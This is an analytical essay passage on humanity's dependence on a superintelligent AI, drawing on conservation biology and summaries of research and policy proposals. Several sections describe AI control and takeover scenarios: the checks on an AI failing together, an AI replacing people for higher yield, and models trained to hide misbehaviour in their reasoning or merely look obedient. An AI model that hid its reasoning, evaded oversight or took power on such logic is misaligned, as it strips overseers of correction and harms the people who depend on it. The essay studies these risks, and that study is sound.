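People who dislike the idea of living in an AI's care may object that the care could fail, that dependence is demeaning, or that unchecked power is wrong. Each objection can be valid even if the others are not.

| Situation | The care may fail | Dependence is demeaning | Unchecked power is wrong |
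|---|---|---|---|
| A dialysis patient with an enforceable right to treatment | Applies | Only if staff treat the patient badly | Hardly applies |
| A slave with a kind master and a farm that feeds him | Applies if the master's kindness may end | Hardly applies, since he feeds himself | Applies fully |
| Kirtland's warbler | Applies | Hard to make sense of for a bird | The agencies have the power, but the bird may lose nothing by it |
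| People whom a perfectly reliable AI supplies with everything | Does not apply | Disputed | Applies fully |
| People whom a perfectly reliable AI leaves alone | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies, though Gaus would disagree |

Conservation biology is most useful on the first complaint, because conservationists have long experience of care that lapses. It is of little use on the third, because it makes no difference to a songbird whether the agency that provides its habitat is accountable to anyone.

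The complaint that dependence is demeaning is the weakest of the three when it rests on need alone. Donaldson and Kymlicka's reply applies to people at least as well as to dogs, and if humanity needed an AI's medicine, it would have no more reason for shame than a patient who needs a hospital. The complaint becomes serious if the AI deliberately keeps people helpless or stops listening to them.

The remaining objection is about power, and no amount of kindness or reliability can resolve it. Making the care more reliable can even make the problem worse. If developers fixed an AI's concern for people so firmly that nobody could ever alter it, they would remove most of the danger that it might abandon humanity, but they would also remove humanity's last means of telling it to stop.

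## What could make such dependence secure, or end it?

The agencies that look after wildlife have to answer to courts and voters, but a superintelligence would not. Making humanity's position secure would therefore require something else to keep the AI looking after people, or a way for people to live without its help.

### Repairs in return for good treatment

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people for their existence. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT test this idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, using a mathematical model in which AIs evolve by natural selection. Kinds of AI that spread faster become more common, whether or not they plan anything or care about anyone.

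The model sorts AIs into lineages, such as all the running copies of one company's model family. The copies share software and data centres, so a single fault can disable all of them. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), every copy either serves people, which uses a share c of the resources it could have used to make more copies, or uses all of them to copy itself.

A fault then strikes the whole lineage with probability p, and its copies need repair. People repair a copy with probability s if it has served them and 1 − s if it has not, so s measures how accurately they reward good behaviour. The lineage may also be able to repair itself.

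Serving people works like insurance. The lineage grows more slowly in ordinary times but gets more repairs after a fault, and because growth compounds, avoiding one disastrous generation can be worth many slightly slower ones. If people judge better than chance and offer nothing except repairs, the fastest-growing lineage is one in which this share of copies serves people:

f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p) × a/(2s − 1)

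Here a is the lineage's capacity to repair itself divided by the repair capacity that people supply. (If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero, and if it gives more than 1, the share is 1.) The first term is the value of the insurance. The second allows for repairs that people mistakenly give to selfish copies, and the third for repairs the AIs can do alone. If faults strike in 5% of generations and serving people costs 10% of a copy's resources, the formula gives these results:

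| How often people judge correctly (s) | AIs' own repair capacity relative to people's (a) | Copies that serve people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 50% |
| 80% | None | 18% |
| 100% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 100% | 53% or more | 0% |

The incentive to treat people well can therefore vanish long before AIs can do without any human help. Lo and Zhao describe two ways this could happen. A lineage can invest in repairing itself, and once self-repair protects it more than serving people does, selection favours dropping the service completely. Or the AIs can multiply until a fixed amount of human repair work makes little difference to any one of them.

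People might also stop checking which AIs have behaved well. Checking takes effort, but everyone benefits from the result, including those who don't check. In the model, if the benefits are fully shared, the people who check gradually disappear.

Selection that favours some service to people may still not keep them alive. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with AIs that could repair themselves, and the human population came out ahead in 52% of them. Chance determined which runs went well for people. In one run, five early faults slowed the AIs' growth, which gave people time to become numerous enough for their repairs to matter. In another, there was only one early fault, and the human population shrank towards zero.

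Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate the quantities involved. The direction of the result is more believable than the numbers, since it depends on little more than the assumption that AIs compete and sometimes break down. But it may not apply to a single superintelligence with no rivals, because natural selection requires competitors. Such an AI could also foresee faults and prepare for them. Mutual need seems to offer real but temporary protection, because the faults that make human repairers valuable also give an advantage to any AI that learns to manage without them.

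### Living off what people produce

An AI that no longer needed repairs might still want the things people make. The economist Henry Thompson considers this case in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, and his central argument is about patience. Suppose an AI rules people who cannot escape. It can seize everything they have at once, worth G, after which they see little point in working and it gets only L each year. Or it can take a moderate amount T every year and leave them enough to make work worthwhile. If δ is the value the AI puts on next year's income as a fraction of this year's, it will prefer the yearly tax when:

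δ × (G − L) ≥ G − T

With made-up values of 100 for G, 30 for T and 10 for L, the AI taxes people if δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since a digital mind can back itself up and need not die. He compares it to an autocrat who protects the tax base. It might promise to limit what it takes to encourage people to produce more, although its only reason to keep the promise would be the income it expected to lose by breaking it.

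In Thompson's analysis, people suffer the worst outcome only if they cannot punish the AI, they cannot move to a rival AI, and the AI is short-sighted. He therefore warns against a proposal by some safety researchers to build AIs that care only about the near future. The researchers hope this would weaken an AI's motive to seek power, but an AI that gained power anyway would have less reason to use it with restraint.

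Thompson's AI can tax or rob people but not replace them, and this omission matters a great deal. Suppose that, for a one-off cost of 200, it could clear people off their land and install machines that yield 40 a year from the following year. The table extends the made-up example and shows each policy's total value to the AI.

| Value of next year's income relative to this year's (δ) | Seize everything, then take what little people make | Tax people forever | Seize everything and replace people |
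|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 123 | 100 | −7 |
| 0.90 | 190 | 300 | 260 |
| 0.95 | 290 | 600 | 660 |

A moderately patient AI would keep people, but a more patient one would replace them, because it would care more about the machines' higher income in later years. Thompson would probably appeal to comparative advantage. An AI that did everything better than people might still leave routine work to them, because its own effort would be worth more elsewhere. This is a good reason to trade with people who are already there, but a weaker reason to let them keep land and energy that machines could use more productively.

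Thompson also considers an AI that wants nothing people have but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they would pay with.

### Overseers who cannot keep up

The usual way to restrain a powerful expert body is to supervise it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this works only while the supervisors are roughly as capable as the body they supervise. He cites central banks as a case where it works. Most legislators know less about money than central bankers do, but with the help of staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. These checks are fairly independent, so a bank that explains itself badly can still face hard questions and lose its governor.

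Rost then imagines a superintelligence with a limited mandate that people must periodically renew and can revoke. He assumes it is at least trying to do its job, but he expects the checks on it to fail together, because they all require supervisors who can judge its work for themselves. Publishing its reasoning would not help if no human could follow it. Judging it by results would also be difficult, because it could anticipate and influence the measures people used.

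The AI's mandate would also tend to grow. Legislatures would give it more tasks because it had done the first ones well. In an emergency, it might exceed its powers and get approval afterwards. And since most problems of government overlap, it could usually find a reason to take on related ones.

The Roman dictator Cincinnatus gave up absolute power after sixteen days in 458 BC, but he lived among people who expected him to resign and could punish him if he didn't. People might hope that the AI would accept correction as willingly, and Rost points out that an AI able to overcome its constraints would accept them only if it wanted to, unless engineers devised a restraint that no amount of intelligence could defeat, which nobody has done. Rost leaves open the possibility that an AI would decide for itself that keeping people's trust was worth it.

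Rost may overstate the importance of understanding the AI. People do not have to follow its reasoning to know that they are hungry, and they could measure food, electricity and medical supplies fairly easily. Slower harms, such as a gradual change in what people want, would be harder to notice. The greater difficulty is overruling the AI, because people who see that their care has lapsed may have no power to restore it.

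Wildlife agreements show that a dependent can be protected without understanding its custodian. The warbler knows nothing of the memorandum that protects it, but it benefits from courts and charities because they can challenge the agencies. An enforcer able to challenge a superintelligence would probably have to be another superintelligence. Rost suggests having several AIs with different goals check one another, which could work if they were independent and at least one took people's side. But people would then depend on the goodwill of these AIs, which could settle their differences at humanity's expense.

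An endowment for humanity would have the same weakness. People could own land, or shares in the companies that run the AIs, but they would keep them only as long as the strongest party respected property rights.

### A bond or a present intention

If nobody outside can make the AI keep providing care, that care depends entirely on the AI's own character. Some companies now publish rules meant to shape that character. In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page document meant to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

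Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, though Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the code, models may not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). They also may not use deception, collusion or any other means to escape the control of the people authorised to direct them, change them or switch them off. The code takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*).

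For now, Microsoft can enforce such a rule by retraining or withdrawing a model that breaks it. Once a model could prevent that, the rule would hold only if the model's goals still favored following it or the model could not break it. A bond ordinarily holds people to a promise after they have changed their minds. Unless training can produce goals that never change, a trained commitment is closer to a present intention, though possibly a very firm one.

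Firm intentions are worth something, since people often keep promises when nobody could punish them for breaking them, and most friendships depend on little else. But people usually learn whom to trust by seeing how others behave when they could get away with betrayal. No AI has yet been stronger than everyone who might punish it, so the good behaviour of AIs so far is limited evidence of how they would behave with that much power.

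Training can also produce AI models that only look obedient. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. In one example from Lo and Zhao's own model, real obedience spreads only if the penalty removes between 12% and 56% of an offender's new copies. Below that range, openly selfish copies do better, and above it, copies that merely look obedient do best, because people sometimes punish the truly obedient ones by mistake.

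An AI's good behaviour can also decline once people lose the power to enforce it. If serving people takes 5% of an AI's resources in each generation and brings no reward, then after 50 generations a fully helpful lineage would have shrunk to about 8% of its original size relative to a selfish one. Fifty AI generations might pass in the years one person spends raising children. This danger arises when AIs compete, and a single AI that copied itself faithfully could avoid it.

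Microsoft's draft is mainly about keeping people in charge, which is different from making an AI care for them. If an AI always accepted shutdown, people would have a check on its power over them, and much of the objection from non-domination would no longer apply. People would then have to worry about whoever held the authority to direct it, since an obedient AI would also obey an order to stop feeding them. The off switch would also be of little use to people who could not live without what the AI supplied, as Minsky warned in 1970.

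### Keeping the means to live without it

For humanity to keep a real choice, some people would have to go on regularly growing food, running power stations and treating patients without the AI's help, because skills fade and equipment wears out. Humanity would then need only restraint from the AI, much as the gray wolf does from people. Self-reliance would also strengthen people's position in the bargaining Thompson describes, because people who can't support themselves can't threaten to produce only enough to live on.

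Like insurance, a reserve of skilled people would have to be paid for every year and might never be needed. If human surgeons lost two patients in every thousand and an AI lost one, an extra patient would also die for every thousand operations that people performed to stay in practice. Firms that kept human staff for this purpose would lose business to firms that did not, so governments would probably have to fund the reserve as they fund armies in peacetime. Citizens might resent paying for it after decades of reliable care. A reserve of farmers and engineers would protect people if the AI neglected them or broke down, but not if it seized the farms.

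### Delaying the custodian

People could also put off building a superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to measure and cap the computing power AI developers use to train and run their systems. He thinks governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain and limits built into the hardware, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers would face strict liability for harm from systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. They could still build powerful tools that lack that combination.

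The great advantage of this proposal is that people would enforce it against other people, while they were still stronger than any AI. Its main drawback is the loss of whatever a superintelligence would have achieved in the meantime, including cures that would come too late for people now alive. Aguirre expects specialised tools to deliver much of the same medicine and science, which would reduce the loss, but nobody knows by how much. Countries would also have to trust that their rivals were not secretly building what they had given up. As developers learned to do more with each chip, governments would have to keep lowering the caps.

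A delay of this kind would manage the threat without removing it, because people would still know how to build a superintelligence. Human independence would be conservation-reliant, with people as their own custodians, and a long enough lapse in enforcement could end that independence. Aguirre would let humanity build more independent systems later if it chose to do so deliberately, once it had the science and institutions to do it safely.

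### Asking the AI to make itself unnecessary

If people already depended on a superintelligence, it could help them become self-reliant again by teaching lost skills, rebuilding equipment and reducing its supplies as they learned to manage. Conservationists have tried reducing their support for animals, but kākāpō staff had to accept that more chicks would die, and people would rightly refuse to accept more human deaths. The AI would therefore have to keep supplies in reserve and withdraw from one region at a time, much as the agencies in Michigan suspended cowbird trapping while researchers monitored the nests.

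Many people might not want to become self-reliant, since it would mean more work and probably worse medicine. If the AI withdrew its supplies anyway, it would be overruling them for their own good. If it let them refuse, their children would grow up dependent because of their parents' choice. As a compromise, the AI could support any community that wanted to live without it and take back anyone who changed their mind.

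Only the AI's own wishes would make it do any of this. A possessive or indifferent AI could ignore a request to leave, while people would have least reason to fear one that was willing to let them go. They would therefore do best to ask early, while the AI was still well disposed towards them and enough of them remembered how to farm.
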